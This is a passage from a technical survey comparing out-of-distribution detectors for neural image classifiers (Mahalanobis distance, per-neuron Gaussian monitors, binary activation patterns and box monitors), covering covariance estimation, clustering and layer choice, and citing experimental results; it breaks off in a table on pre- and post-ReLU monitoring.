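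Kamoi and Kobayashi tested which directions in activation space help the Mahalanobis distance detect OOD inputs. They used a ResNet (a type of deep convolutional network) trained on CIFAR-10, with SVHN (photographs of house numbers) as OOD data. The nine directions with the largest variance, out of 512, accounted for about 70% of the total variance. A distance based on those nine had an AUROC of 0.881, slightly below the 0.893 of Euclidean distance. A distance based on the other 503 had an AUROC of 0.941, about the same as the full Mahalanobis distance at 0.939.

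Classification, by contrast, depended mostly on the first nine directions. A simple classifier that used only those nine was 94.1% accurate, as good as one that used all 512, while one that used the remaining directions was 20.5% accurate. Most of the detection signal in this test therefore came from information that contributes little to classification. Kamoi and Kobayashi also replaced the class means with a single mean for the whole training set, and the AUROC stayed at 0.939.

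This finding undermines the original justification for the detector. If the activations of every class are Gaussian with a shared covariance, Bayes' rule gives class probabilities in the same form that a softmax layer computes. Lee and colleagues concluded from this known result that the activations of a softmax classifier might also be Gaussian. As support, they showed that assigning each image to the class with the smallest Mahalanobis distance was about as accurate as using the network's own output.

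But the implication runs only one way, since activations with other distributions can also feed a softmax layer. Expanding the distance shows what is missing:

(h − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h − μ_c) = hᵀΣ⁻¹h − 2μ_cᵀΣ⁻¹h + μ_cᵀΣ⁻¹μ_c

The term hᵀΣ⁻¹h is the same for every class, so it cancels out of the class probabilities, but it remains in the detector's score, where it can grow very large for an unusual input. Good classification accuracy is therefore weak evidence that the model fits the density well enough for OOD detection.

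### Altering the input before scoring it

Lee and colleagues add an optional step that changes the image slightly before the detector scores it:

x̂ = x − ε · sign(∇ₓ d(x))

Here d(x) is the squared distance to the nearest class mean, and its gradient, ∇ₓ d(x), shows how the distance changes with each pixel. The step changes every pixel by a small amount ε in the direction that should reduce this distance. The network then processes the altered image, and the detector scores the new activations. The method works if the step reduces the distance more for ID images than for OOD images.

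For a ResNet trained on CIFAR-10 and tested with SVHN, this step raised the AUROC from 0.939 to 0.983 and cut FPR95 from 45.5% to 7.7%. Also combining scores from several layers gave an AUROC of 0.991 and an FPR95 of 3.6%. However, Lee and colleagues tuned ε and the layer weights on 1,000 ID images and 1,000 SVHN images. When they tuned on adversarial images instead, the complete method's FPR95 rose to 24.2%, so much of its performance on this pair of datasets depended on tuning with SVHN images.

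The step also makes the detector slower and more intrusive, because it has to calculate a gradient through the network and then run the network again. The basic score needs only the activations from the first run.

### How closely activations follow a Gaussian

Hashemi and colleagues checked their Gaussian assumption by plotting twelve histograms of activations, each for one randomly chosen neuron from one of three layers in networks for four datasets. They drew a Gaussian curve with the measured mean and standard deviation over each histogram. They found four of the fits very accurate and five slightly off, and concluded that the activations were closer to Gaussian than to uniform.

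This support is limited because each layer contributed only one neuron. Three of the four accurate fits also include negative values, which ReLU cannot produce, so they probably show values that had not passed through ReLU. The five weaker fits cover only non-negative values.

ReLU sets every negative pre-activation to zero, which creates a spike at zero in the distribution of activations. *ReAct* (2021) models this with a rectified Gaussian, a Gaussian variable whose negative values are replaced by zero. Suppose a neuron's pre-activation has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Half of its activations are then zero, and the activations have a mean of 0.40 and a standard deviation of 0.58. The interval μ ± 2σ runs from −0.77 to 1.57 and contains 94% of the activations, close to the intended 95%. But no activation can fall below the interval, so this neuron can lose its vote only when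 its activation exceeds 1.57.

The interval fits other distributions worse. If a neuron is off for half the images of a class and has an activation of 2 for the rest, its mean and standard deviation are both 1. Its interval runs from −1 to 3, so an activation of 1 gets a vote even though it never occurred in training. A neuron that was off for every training image has a standard deviation of zero, so an input that activates it at all loses its vote. This is sensible for the per-neuron monitor, but the same neuron makes the Mahalanobis detector's covariance matrix impossible to invert.

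The shared covariance is a separate assumption, and it fails even in simple networks. When Ahuja and colleagues trained a network on only the digits 0 and 1 and plotted its two outputs, the two clusters clearly had different shapes. They also compared shared and separate covariances in a network trained on all ten digits, with clothing images as OOD data. In the last layer, the AUROCs were almost equal, at 0.921 and 0.918. In the layer before it, separate covariances raised the AUROC from 0.753 to 0.935. However, a shared covariance was slightly better in some of their tests on CIFAR-10.

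Müller and Hein (2025), in *Mahalanobis++*, ran a more thorough test on networks trained on ImageNet, a collection of more than a million photographs in 1,000 classes. They compared the lengths of vectors, because the length of a high-dimensional Gaussian vector hardly varies. If a vector has 1,024 independent Gaussian features, each with a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, its length is nearly always between 30 and 34, because unusually large and small entries balance out. For SwinV2-B, a network with 1,024 features in its penultimate layer, they found that the real activation vectors varied much more in length than vectors drawn from the fitted Gaussians, both within classes and between them.

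They also measured how much each class's variance differed from the shared variance, averaged over all directions. The mean squared relative difference was 0.26 for SwinV2-B, a typical error of about 50%. For another network, ViT-B16-augreg, it was 0.05, a typical error of about 22%, and the lengths of its activation vectors varied roughly as a Gaussian model predicts.

Detection was better where the Gaussians fit the activations better. On NINCO, a set of photographs from classes outside ImageNet, the Mahalanobis detector had an FPR95 of 58.2% with SwinV2-B and 31.3% with ViT-B16-augreg, although SwinV2-B was the more accurate classifier. With SwinV2-B, the detector gave low scores to short activation vectors whether the image was ID or OOD, so it accepted many OOD images because their vectors were short. Müller and Hein corrected much of this by rescaling every vector to the same length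 before fitting the Gaussians.

### Estimating a large covariance matrix

Even if the activations were exactly Gaussian, the engineer would have to estimate Σ from a limited number of images. A matrix for 2,048 features contains about 2.1 million distinct variances and covariances, while CIFAR-10 has 5,000 training images per class. With fewer images than features, the training data have no variance in some directions, so the estimated matrix has no inverse. *Modeling the Distribution of Normal Data in Pre-Trained Deep Features* (2020) adds that the estimate is already unstable when the number of features is a sizeable fraction of the number of images.

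Maciejewski, Walkowiak and Szyc (2022) demonstrated the instability with simulated data in *Out-of-distribution Detection in High-dimensional Data Using Mahalanobis Distance*. They drew training and test points from the same Gaussian distribution with 2,000 independent features, then fitted a model to 5,000 training points. The test points lay much further from the model than the training points did.

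The squared distances of the training points average 2,000 by construction. For new points from the same distribution, the expected value is about dn/(n − d − 1), where n is the number of training points. With n = 5,000 this is 3,334, so new points lie at a distance of about 58 instead of 45. By chance, the estimated variance is too small in some directions, and inverting the matrix exaggerates any deviation along them. In the simulation, an OOD point had to lie more than 62 from the centre to stand out. With 20,000 training points, this limit fell to 50.

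An engineer who set the alarm threshold from the training images would therefore get far too many false alarms. Using separate ID images would correct the false-alarm rate but not recover the lost sensitivity. When Maciejewski and colleagues shifted the OOD points by 8 units, a detector fitted to 5,000 training points could not separate them from the test points, and one fitted to 50,000 did better. The task is difficult even with the exact covariance, because a shift of 8 adds only 64 to a squared distance that varies by about 63 from point to point. A shift of 32 adds 1,024 and was easy to detect despite the estimation errors.

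Sharing one covariance across classes makes more images available for the estimate. For CIFAR-10, the number rises from 5,000 to 50,000. Another option is to keep only the variances and set all the covariances to zero. This diagonal version uses the same statistics as the per-neuron monitor but adds up squared deviations instead of counting votes. Maciejewski and colleagues compared the AUROCs of these variants on real networks:

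| Distance | CIFAR-10 network, SVHN as OOD | CIFAR-10 network, CIFAR-100 as OOD | CIFAR-100 network, SVHN as OOD | CIFAR-100 network, CIFAR-10 as OOD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis, one covariance per class | 0.89 | 0.86 | 0.81 | 0.69 |
| Mahalanobis, shared covariance | 0.91 | 0.78 | 0.82 | 0.66 |
| Diagonal covariance | 0.87 | 0.86 | 0.86 | 0.70 |
| Euclidean, no covariance | 0.93 | 0.87 | 0.75 | 0.73 |

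The Euclidean distance was best in three of the four tests and worst in the other. The shared covariance was clearly the worst at separating CIFAR-10 from CIFAR-100, even though it was estimated from ten times as many images as each per-class covariance. Estimation error alone therefore cannot explain this result. The features of the two datasets may differ mainly in high-variance directions, to which the inverse covariance gives less weight. *Decodable but Not Detectable* (2026) studies this problem and the extent to which better covariance estimates can correct it.

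### Shrinkage and dimension reduction

The most common repair is shrinkage, which mixes the estimated matrix with a simpler one:

Σ_shrunk = (1 − α)Σ + α v̄ I

Here I is the identity matrix, v̄ is the average variance of the features, and α is a number between 0 and 1. Shrinkage pulls every λᵢ towards the average. In the earlier two-neuron example, α = 0.1 changes the variances along the two directions from 1.9 and 0.1 to 1.81 and 0.19. The squared distance of the strange combination then falls from 20 to 10.5, while that of the ordinary one rises from 1.05 to 1.10. A variance of zero would become 0.1, which makes the matrix invertible. The Ledoit–Wolf method, a standard version of shrinkage, calculates the α that should bring the result closest to the true covariance.

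Shrinkage helps most when data are scarce. Talur, Smirnov and Missault (2023), in *Few-Shot Out of Domain Intent Detection with Covariance Corrected Mahalanobis Distance*, tested it on requests to chatbots, where the OOD inputs were requests of an unfamiliar type. They trained a language model with 768 features on five examples per type. The AUROC was 0.85 when they estimated the covariance from the same 60 examples, and 0.99 when they estimated it from about 30,000 examples without retraining the model. The features therefore already contained the information needed to detect OOD inputs, and the lower AUROC was due to the poor covariance estimate.

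With only 60 examples, shrinkage raised the AUROC from 0.85 to 0.94, and a diagonal covariance did almost as well. On another dataset, with 1,500 examples, shrinkage made no difference. *Data Invariants to Understand Unsupervised Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) likewise reports that shrinkage had little effect on a Mahalanobis detector for images.

Some implementations, such as the one in *Igeood* (2022), avoid the inversion problem by using a pseudo-inverse. The pseudo-inverse inverts the covariance matrix only in directions where the training data vary and gives every other direction a weight of zero. A deviation in a direction where the training data never vary therefore adds nothing to the score, although it should be very strong evidence that the input is out of distribution.

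Dimension reduction removes such directions. Principal component analysis (PCA) sorts the directions by variance, and the engineer keeps the highest-variance ones, enough to cover a chosen share of the total. In *Out-Of-Distribution Detection With Subspace Techniques And Probabilistic Modeling Of Features* (2020), Ndiour, Ahuja and Tickoo found that activations from the outermost monitored layer of a CIFAR-10 network, with 512 features, occupied only 85 dimensions, and that 29 of these were enough to keep 99.5% of the variance. With so few dimensions, even a separate covariance for each class is easy to estimate.

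The drawback is that an OOD input may differ from the training data only in the directions that PCA has removed. Ndiour and colleagues so also measured the part of each activation vector that the reduced version could not reproduce. Against SVHN, this reconstruction error gave an AUROC of 0.967 in the outermost layer, compared with 0.952 for the Mahalanobis distance. One monitored layer further in, it gave 0.485 compared with 0.864, so it is not a dependable replacement for the Mahalanobis distance.

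Studies disagree about how valuable the low-variance directions are. *ReMaD* (2026) keeps only 95% of the variance because the inverse covariance magnifies noise in the remaining directions. Kamoi and Kobayashi got almost all of their detection performance from directions outside the top nine. These results are compatible, since a low-variance direction can still be measured reliably with enough training images. But a fixed cut-off cannot distinguish a direction that is stable in the training data from one that is badly estimated. *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts* (Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier, 2025), a large benchmark, found that the best kind of PCA depended on the network. One projection for all classes helped many detectors on convolutional networks, while projections fitted to the predicted class worked better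 on fine-tuned transformers, which process an image as a set of patches.

### Storage and computation

The table compares the memory needed to monitor one layer of a CIFAR-10 network with 50,000 training images and ten classes. It assumes four bytes per number, except for binary patterns, which use one bit per feature.

| What the detector stores | 512 features | 2,048 features |
|---|---|---|
| Mean and standard deviation of each neuron for each class | 0.04 MB | 0.16 MB |
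| Class means and one shared covariance | 1.1 MB | 16.9 MB |
| Class means and ten separate covariances | 10.5 MB | 168 MB |
| Binary pattern of every training image | 3.2 MB | 12.8 MB |
| Activation values of every training image | 102 MB | 410 MB |

The per-neuron monitor is by far the smallest. The Mahalanobis detector needs less memory than the binary patterns when there are 512 features but more when there are 2,048, because its covariance matrix grows with the square of the number of features. A training set ten times as large would make the list of patterns ten times as long but would not change the size of the Gaussian models.

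Computation follows a similar pattern. The per-neuron monitor makes two comparisons per neuron. The Mahalanobis detector can first multiply the activations by a whitening matrix, which rescales every direction to a variance of 1, and then measure ordinary distances to the class means. With 512 features, the multiplication takes about 262,000 steps and the distances to ten class means take another 5,000. Searching the 5,000 binary patterns of one class takes about 40,000 steps on a processor that handles 64 bits at a time. The binary search therefore takes fewer steps here, but it would take more than the Mahalanobis detector with ten times as many training images.

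Gaussian models are also easy to extend. To add a class, Lee and colleagues calculate its mean and covariance, then update the shared covariance matrix by a weighted average, without revisiting the original training images. A single odd image affects a Gaussian model much less than it affects a list of binary patterns, since it contributes only 1/5,000 of the mean in a class of 5,000 images.

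## What each representation keeps and what it discards

A small invented example shows how the detectors can disagree. Suppose that a class has four training images and that the monitored layer has two ReLU neurons, with these activation vectors:

(2, 0), (3, 0), (0, 2), (0, 3)

In every image one neuron is on and the other is off, so the binary detector stores two patterns, 10 and 01. For the Gaussian detectors, each neuron has a mean of 1.25 and a standard deviation of about 1.30, so the interval μ ± 2σ runs from −1.35 to 3.85. The neurons' correlation is −0.93 because one is always off when the other is on.

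The table shows how each detector scores three new inputs. For comparison, the squared Mahalanobis distances of the training vectors are 1.6 and 2.4.

| New activation vector | Bits differing from the nearest stored pattern | Votes in the per-neuron monitor | Squared Mahalanobis distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| (30, 0) | 0 | 1 of 2 | 3,163 |
| (1.25, 1.25) | 1 | 2 of 2 | 0 |
| (3, 3) | 1 | 2 of 2 | 49 |

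Under strict settings, patterns must match exactly and the per-neuron monitor requires both votes. With these settings, the binary detector accepts (30, 0) because the pattern 10 is on its list, even though the first neuron is ten times as active as it ever was in training. Both Gaussian detectors reject this input.

The binary detector rejects the second input, (1.25, 1.25), because no training image turned both neurons on. Both Gaussian detectors give it the best possible score because it is exactly the class mean. The third input combines two activations that each occurred in training, but never in the same image, so only the Mahalanobis detector of the two Gaussian detectors rejects it.

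Looser settings remove most of these differences. With γ = 1, the binary detector would accept all three inputs, as would a per-neuron monitor that required only one vote.

### The shape of the accepted region

A Mahalanobis detector with one mean per class accepts the vectors inside an ellipse, or its equivalent in more dimensions. An ellipse is convex, so it contains the straight line between any two of its points. If it includes (2, 0) and (0, 2), it must also include (1, 1), so no alarm threshold lets a single Gaussian accept both groups of training vectors and reject the gap between them. The binary detector accepts every point on the two axes except the origin, so it rejects the gap but accepts arbitrarily large activations along either axis.

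In their 2023 tutorial, Cheng and colleagues describe non-convex regions as a main advantage of monitors from the formal-methods community, which applies mathematical proof to software. They count the per-neuron monitor as a step toward such regions, because tolerating a few missing votes makes its accepted region non-convex. In two dimensions, for example, requiring one vote out of two gives a cross with infinitely long arms. But the class mean still receives every vote, so voting cannot exclude a gap in the middle of the class's activations.

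A list of patterns can also record relationships that a covariance matrix cannot. Take three neurons with these training vectors:

(0, 0, 0), (0, 2, 2), (2, 0, 2), (2, 2, 0)

Binary patterns can keep a dependence among three neurons that a Gaussian model discards. Suppose each neuron outputs 0 or 2, and the training vectors are (0, 0, 0), (2, 2, 0), (2, 0, 2) and (0, 2, 2), in equal numbers. Either none or exactly two of the neurons are on. Each neuron has a mean of 1 and a variance of 1, and every pair has a covariance of zero. The Gaussian model uses only these means, variances and covariances, so it misses the dependence among all three neurons. It gives a new vector, (2, 2, 2), a squared Mahalanobis distance of 3, the same as every training vector. The new vector's binary pattern, 111, does not match any training pattern, so comparing patterns detects it.

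### Scaling an input

The vector (30, 0) is extreme, but it would be easy to produce in a network without biases, the constants that neurons add to their weighted sums. The pre-activation is then z = Σ wᵢxᵢ, and multiplying every input by a positive number c gives

Σ wᵢ(c·xᵢ) = c·z

The sign of z stays the same, so the neuron's bit does too, and its activation is multiplied by c. The next layer's inputs are therefore also multiplied by c, and the same argument applies to that layer. Pooling doesn't change this, because the largest or average value in a grid is also multiplied by c. *Deep ReLU Networks Have Surprisingly Few Activation Patterns* (2019) includes this proof. The inputs that share a pattern in such a network form a cone with its tip at zero. Finkel, Fu and Wu (2026) start from this fact in their algebraic study of patterns, *Canonical activation patterns and ReLU pattern varieties*.

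If a training image produces activations (3, 0) in a bias-free network, the same image multiplied by ten produces (30, 0). Both have the binary pattern (1, 0), so the distance to the stored pattern is zero and changing γ cannot help a binary detector. Scaling doesn't change the NAP detector's ranks either. It does increase the network's confidence. If the raw outputs of two classes differ by 1, the leading class has a softmax probability of 73%. After scaling by ten, the outputs differ by 10 and the probability is 99.995%.

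The squared Mahalanobis distance, by contrast, grows roughly with the square of c. Shrunken inputs are harder for the per-neuron monitor to detect. For example, multiplying (2, 0) by 0.1 gives (0.2, 0), which still gets both votes even though its squared Mahalanobis distance is 21.

With a bias b, the scaled pre-activation is c·Σ wᵢxᵢ + b, which has the same sign as Σ wᵢxᵢ + b/c. Scaling the input by c therefore affects the bits in the same way as dividing every bias in the network by c. For example, a neuron with a weighted sum of 1 and a bias of −3 has a pre-activation of −2, so it is off. If the input is four times as large, the pre-activation is 1 and the neuron turns on.

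As an input is scaled up, the biases matter less and its activation pattern eventually stops changing. *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) proves that, for every input, all sufficiently large multiples lie in a single linear region. If the final pattern is on a binary detector's list of accepted patterns, the detector will accept the input no matter how much further it is scaled.

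This effect is limited in practice. Trained networks normally have biases, and pixel values have a maximum, as Hein and colleagues point out. An image whose brightest pixel is at half the maximum can be scaled up by at most a factor of two. Many systems also subtract an average pixel value before passing the image to the network, so a brighter photograph is no longer an exact multiple of the original. The proof does not establish how often a camera will produce inputs along the direction in which the bits are insensitive.

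### Evidence that size matters

*ReAct* reports average activations in the penultimate layer of a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet. On ID images, the average was nearly the same for every neuron. On photographs of unfamiliar plants and animals, the averages varied much more from neuron to neuron, and some were sharply higher. On–off bits would record little of this difference.

The same work tested the effect of capping activations at a fixed value, using a detector that computes the energy score from the network's raw outputs. The AUROC, averaged over four OOD datasets, was 0.862 with no cap, 0.930 with a cap of 1.00, 0.741 with a cap of 0.50 and 0.576 with a cap of 0.06. About 90% of ID activations exceed 0.06, so the lowest cap leaves little more than on–off information.

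A cap of 1.00 improved detection by removing very large activations, which had made the network overconfident on OOD images. Lower caps removed more of the size information and made detection much worse. This is only indirect evidence about binary patterns, because the output layer was not designed for such small activations, and the classifier's accuracy fell from 75% to 1% at the lowest cap. A detector that compares patterns directly does not depend on the output layer in this way.

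### Two differences at once

The NAP detector stores binary activation patterns and searches for the nearest training example, while the Mahalanobis detector uses activation values and fits a Gaussian distribution to them. Because the detectors differ in both respects, comparing their results cannot show whether bits are better or worse than values.

The two-neuron example makes it possible to change one thing at a time:

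| Information used | Method of comparison | Score of a training vector | Score of (30, 0) | Score of (1.25, 1.25) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bits | Distance to the nearest stored pattern | 0 | 0, accept | 1, reject |
| Bits | Probability from how often each neuron is on | 0.25 | 0.25, accept | 0.25, accept |
| Values | Distance to the nearest stored vector | 1 | 27, reject | 1.46, reject |
| Values | Squared Mahalanobis distance | 1.6 or 2.4 | 3,163, reject | 0, accept |

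In the second row, each neuron is on for half of the training images. A model that treats the neurons as independent gives every pattern a probability of ½ × ½, so it cannot distinguish 11 from 10. In the third row, the training score is each vector's distance to its nearest neighbour among the other three.

The detectors that use activation values reject (30, 0), and those that search stored examples reject (1.25, 1.25). The binary detector therefore rejects the second input because it searches stored examples, not because it uses binary patterns. A nearest-neighbour search on activation values rejects both inputs but needs much more memory.

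*Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors* (2022) presents a detector of this kind. It measures the distance from a new feature vector to its k-th nearest neighbour among the training vectors, without assuming any distribution, but it first rescales every vector to length 1. In the example, (30, 0) and (3, 0) both become (1, 0), so this detector would accept (30, 0), as the binary one does. Rescaling preserves the relative sizes of the activations, so (3, 0.1) would stay very close to (3, 0), whereas the binary detector would assign it the new pattern 11.

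Binary patterns don't require a fitted distribution, so they also avoid the poor Gaussian fits described earlier. In *Detecting and Learning Out-of-Distribution Data in the Open world* (2023), a statistical test rejected the Gaussian assumption for the feature vectors of every class at the 5% significance level. With thousands of vectors per class, such a test can reject the assumption even when departures from a Gaussian are too small to affect detection.

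The earlier experiment by Yahiaoui and colleagues comes closer to isolating the effect of using bits, because it changed the feature but kept the method the same.

### The box monitor

The box monitor uses activation values and allows for separate groups within a class. Henzinger, Lukina and Schilling (2019), in *Outside the Box*, build it in three steps:

1. Collect the activation vectors of all the correctly classified training images of a class.
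2. Divide them into clusters with k-means, an algorithm that assigns each vector to its nearest cluster centre, moves each centre to the average of its vectors, and repeats.
3. Draw the smallest possible box around each cluster, by recording the lowest and highest activation of every neuron.

The k-means algorithm requires the number of clusters in advance, so Henzinger and colleagues increase it until the clusters stop becoming noticeably tighter. At run time, the monitor accepts an image if its vector lies in any of the boxes for the predicted class.

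A single box around the four vectors in the two-neuron example would run from 0 to 3 for both neurons. It would reject (30, 0) but accept (1.25, 1.25) and (3, 3). With two clusters, one box covers activations from 2 to 3 on the first neuron and exactly 0 on the second, and the other covers exactly 0 on the first and 2 to 3 on the second. The two-box monitor rejects all three inputs.

It would also reject (2.5, 0.01), which probably comes from an ordinary image. The engineer can prevent such false alarms by widening the boxes by a fixed margin. Widening them by a percentage would not help here, because a side of zero width would stay at zero.

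The monitor never rejects an image that was used to build it. Its limits define a box that can support formal proofs about the network, as the tutorial by Cheng and colleagues explains. An engineer can try to prove that no vector inside the box leads the remaining layers to an unsafe output. The monitor then checks at run time that the vector is inside. The proof would not hold for a monitor that accepts vectors with some neurons outside their intervals, because those neurons could have any value.

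Boxes also take little memory and computation, with only two numbers to store and check for each neuron. *Customizable Reference Runtime Monitoring of Neural Networks using Resolution Boxes* (2021) considered more flexible shapes, including general polyhedra, and chose boxes partly for this reason. Henzinger and colleagues also tried more precise shapes but did not get convincing results.

A box still discards the correlations within its cluster and how often each activation occurred. Because it treats an activation seen once the same as one seen a thousand times, it is sensitive to outliers. Suppose a neuron has a mean activation of 3 and a standard deviation of 0.5 over 4,999 images, and one further image gives it an activation of 20. The box has to stretch to 20, while the Gaussian interval only widens from 2.00–4.00 to about 1.89–4.11.

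### The 2021 contest with the per-neuron monitor

In 2021, Hashemi and colleagues compared their per-neuron monitor with the box monitor on datasets of digits, clothing and German traffic signs, and on CIFAR-10. For each dataset, they trained networks on the first few classes and treated the remaining classes as OOD, then repeated the test with different numbers of training classes. Both monitors covered all the fully connected hidden layers.

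Because the box monitor only accepts or rejects, Hashemi and colleagues set the per-neuron monitor's vote threshold in each test to give the two monitors similar false-alarm rates. The per-neuron monitor's detection rate was then mostly similar or better, and clearly better on CIFAR-10. They acknowledged that both monitors sometimes detected too little, or raised too many false alarms, for industrial use.

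This result surprised them, because their per-neuron monitor ignores the correlations that the boxes partly capture. They concluded that accounting for correlation matters less than tolerating outliers through voting. But unlike the per-neuron monitor, the box monitor uses clusters, sets its limits at the most extreme training values and requires every neuron to be within them. The per-neuron monitor's advantage could come from its narrower intervals or its tolerance of missing votes, and the experiment could not show how either monitor would perform with the other's treatment of clusters.

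### Adding clusters to the Gaussian monitor

Hashemi, Křetínský and colleagues (2024) later combined the two designs in *Gaussian-Based and Outside-the-Box Runtime Monitoring Join Forces*. They divide each class into clusters with k-means, then calculate a mean and standard deviation for every neuron in each cluster. For a new image, the monitor finds the nearest cluster centre of the predicted class and counts the votes using that cluster's intervals.

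In the two-neuron example, the first neuron has a mean of 2.5 and a standard deviation of 0.5 in one cluster, so its interval runs from 1.5 to 3.5. The second neuron is always at 0. The vector (1.25, 1.25) is equally far from both cluster centres and gets no votes from either cluster, although it got every vote without clustering.

For the main test, they monitored the 64 neurons of the last hidden layer in a CIFAR-10 network, before ReLU. They also tried clustering with a joint Gaussian scored by Mahalanobis distance. They set every threshold to accept 90% of correctly classified ID images, and counted only inputs that the network misclassified. The table gives the percentage of these inputs that raised an alarm:

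| Misclassified inputs | Per-neuron, no clusters | Per-neuron, three clusters | Joint Gaussian, no clusters | Joint Gaussian, three clusters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic signs | 19 | 39 | 57 | 43 |
| CIFAR-100 images | 3 | 20 | 25 | 21 |
| Textures | 4 | 15 | 12 | 8 |
| CIFAR-10 with black and white specks | 2 | 26 | 16 | 11 |
| CIFAR-10 with altered contrast | 12 | 32 | 42 | 33 |
| Unaltered CIFAR-10 | 5 | 22 | 24 | 16 |

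Clustering improved the per-neuron monitor on all eleven kinds of input tested, including the six shown here. This weakens the conclusion from 2021, since the monitor used voting both with and without clusters. However, the improvement may not come only from correlation, because clustering also better describes a single neuron whose activations fall into two groups.

The joint Gaussian without clusters is better evidence that correlation matters. Like the unclustered per-neuron monitor, it describes each neuron with a single mean and variance, but it adds the covariances, and it beat that monitor on all eleven kinds of input. Covariance may not account for all of this advantage, because the joint Gaussian also scores how far each neuron deviates. Against the clustered per-neuron monitor, it was better on six kinds of input and worse on five, so a few clusters per class may recover much of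 the same information as a full covariance matrix.

The gains from clustering were less clear for a network trained on traffic signs. When the unfamiliar inputs were CIFAR-10 images, clustering raised detection from 54% to 75%. But an unclustered monitor on the previous layer's activations reached 70%, so changing the layer gave most of the benefit without clustering.

Clustering made the joint Gaussian worse on every kind of input, and three clusters made it worse than two did. The main reason is more likely to be that k-means cut a single elongated cloud of vectors into pieces than that each cluster had fewer images. A joint Gaussian can already describe such a cloud, and the pieces may be less Gaussian than the whole. If 5,000 images are split evenly into three clusters, each covariance matrix for 64 neurons is still based on about 1,667 images. The formula given earlier then implies that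 estimation error inflates the squared distances of new ID images by only about 4%.

The unclustered per-neuron monitor's low detection rates also need explaining, because it caught less than 10% of the misclassified inputs for nine of the eleven kinds of input. The thresholds allowed alarms on up to 10% of correctly classified ID images, and a monitor that raised alarms at random on 10% of all inputs would catch 10% of the misclassified ones.

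One possible reason is the weakness that (1.25, 1.25) illustrates. Misclassified images that produce moderate values close to the class means can get more votes than ordinary images. Another possible reason is that votes are whole numbers, so the false-alarm rate moves in jumps. If one threshold gave 4% false alarms and the next gave 13%, an engineer with a limit of 10% would have to choose 4%, and random alarms at that rate would catch only 4% of errors. Some of the apparent gain from clustering would then come from a false-alarm rate closer to the limit. But random alarms within the limit could not produce the clustered monitor's detection rates of 15% to 39%, so this can't explain the whole gain.

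The same study also tested clustered monitors that covered only the neurons with the most influence on the output, and the results may show such jumps. On images with black and white specks, detection fell from 26% with all 64 neurons to 12% with 48, then rose to 17% with 32 and 23% with 16. Whole-number thresholds could produce this sequence, which a steady loss of information would not.

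## Choice of layer

In the traffic-sign test above, moving the unclustered Gaussian monitor back by one layer helped almost as much as clustering did. The performance of binary detectors also depends heavily on which layer they use. In both families, the best layer varies with the kind of unfamiliar input.

### What early and late layers respond to

The first convolutional layers respond to edges, textures and patches of colour, which occur in almost every photograph. Later layers combine these into object parts, and the last layers combine the parts into features that separate the training classes. A corrupted image and a new kind of object therefore tend to stand out in different layers.

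Suppose an early filter subtracts each pixel's brightness from its neighbour's. On a uniformly bright patch of clear sky, it outputs 0. If noise shifts each pixel up or down by as much as 10, the outputs across the patch can range from −20 to 20. Later layers may change much less, because training tends to make a network less sensitive to details that don't affect the class. By contrast, a new animal such as a dog has much the same edges and fur as a cat, so a difference can appear only in later layers, where the network combines these features.

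*Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* (2024) tracks the largest activation in each layer and finds that new classes look like ID data in the early layers and differ only later. SVHN's images of house numbers, by contrast, stand out in the early layers of a CIFAR-10 network because their low-level statistics differ from those of CIFAR-10's photographs, but their activations become more similar to those of ID images in later layers. A detector that uses only the last layer can therefore miss evidence that was clear in earlier layers.

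Guglielmo and Masana (2025), in *Leveraging Intermediate Representations for Better Out-of-Distribution Detection*, measured the AUROC at every layer of a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10. Their score was an "energy" that condenses a layer's activations into one number, rather than a binary pattern or a Gaussian model. No layer was best for everything. Early layers detected corruptions well, while the best layers for detecting new classes were later on average.

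Guglielmo and Masana also picked the best hidden layer for each OOD dataset. This gave an average AUROC of 0.903 on near-OOD data and 0.960 on far-OOD data, compared with 0.876 and 0.912 for the network's output. These figures are upper limits because they used OOD labels to choose both the layer and the direction of the score. The direction varied because OOD images had lower energy than ID images in some layers and higher energy in others. When they fitted a Mahalanobis detector to the energies of all layers using only ID data, the AUROC fell to 0.665 on near-OOD data and 0.876 on far-OOD data. The hidden layers held useful information, but the ID data alone was not enough to identify which layers to rely on.

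### The per-neuron monitor on digits

In 2021, Hashemi and colleagues varied which layers of the small MNIST classifier their per-neuron monitor covered. The classifier's fully connected hidden layers are layers 5 to 8.

| Monitored layers | OOD inputs detected (%) | False alarms (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Only 5 (320 neurons) | 44.6 | 8.7 |
| Only 6 (160 neurons) | 69.2 | 5.3 |
| Only 7 (80 neurons) | 73.0 | 5.4 |
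| Only 8 (40 neurons) | 73.5 | 6.4 |
| 5 and 6 | 70.3 | 8.3 |
| 7 and 8 | 76.4 | 6.8 |
| 6, 7 and 8 | 79.5 | 7.5 |
| 5, 6, 7 and 8 | 80.0 | 9.8 |

Layer 5 is clearly the worst single layer, with the fewest detections and the most false alarms. The differences among the other three are small. Layer 8 gains half a percentage point over layer 7 but produces more false alarms.

When Hashemi and colleagues added layer 6 to layer 5, the figure in the false-alarm column fell from 8.7% to 8.3%. The monitor raises an alarm if any layer has too few votes, so with fixed thresholds an extra layer can never remove an alarm. The drop therefore suggests that the column gives the share of alarms that were false, as the paper defines it. That share could fall because the number of correct alarms rose sharply.

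On that reading, for every 1,000 OOD digits, layer 8 alone gives 735 correct alarms and about 50 false ones. Layers 6, 7 and 8 together give 795 correct alarms and about 64 false ones. Adding layer 5 raises the correct alarms by five, to 800, and the false alarms by more than 20, to about 87.

The experiment supports using late layers only in a narrow range of cases. It didn't test the convolutional layers, and the study's main tests used digits left out of training as OOD inputs, which are new classes rather than corrupted images.

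### Before or after ReLU

An engineer can record a layer's values before or after ReLU. In 2024, Hashemi and colleagues compared the two for the clustered Gaussian monitor on a CIFAR-10 network. The table gives the percentage of misclassified inputs that raised an alarm in the last two hidden layers:

| Misclassified inputs | Second-to-last layer, before ReLU | Second-to-last layer, after ReLU | Last layer, before ReLU | Last layer, after ReLU |
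|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic signs | 37 | 7 | 39 | 3 |
| CIFAR-100 images | 12 | 1 | 20 | 1 |
| Textures | 7 | 1 | 15 | 0 |
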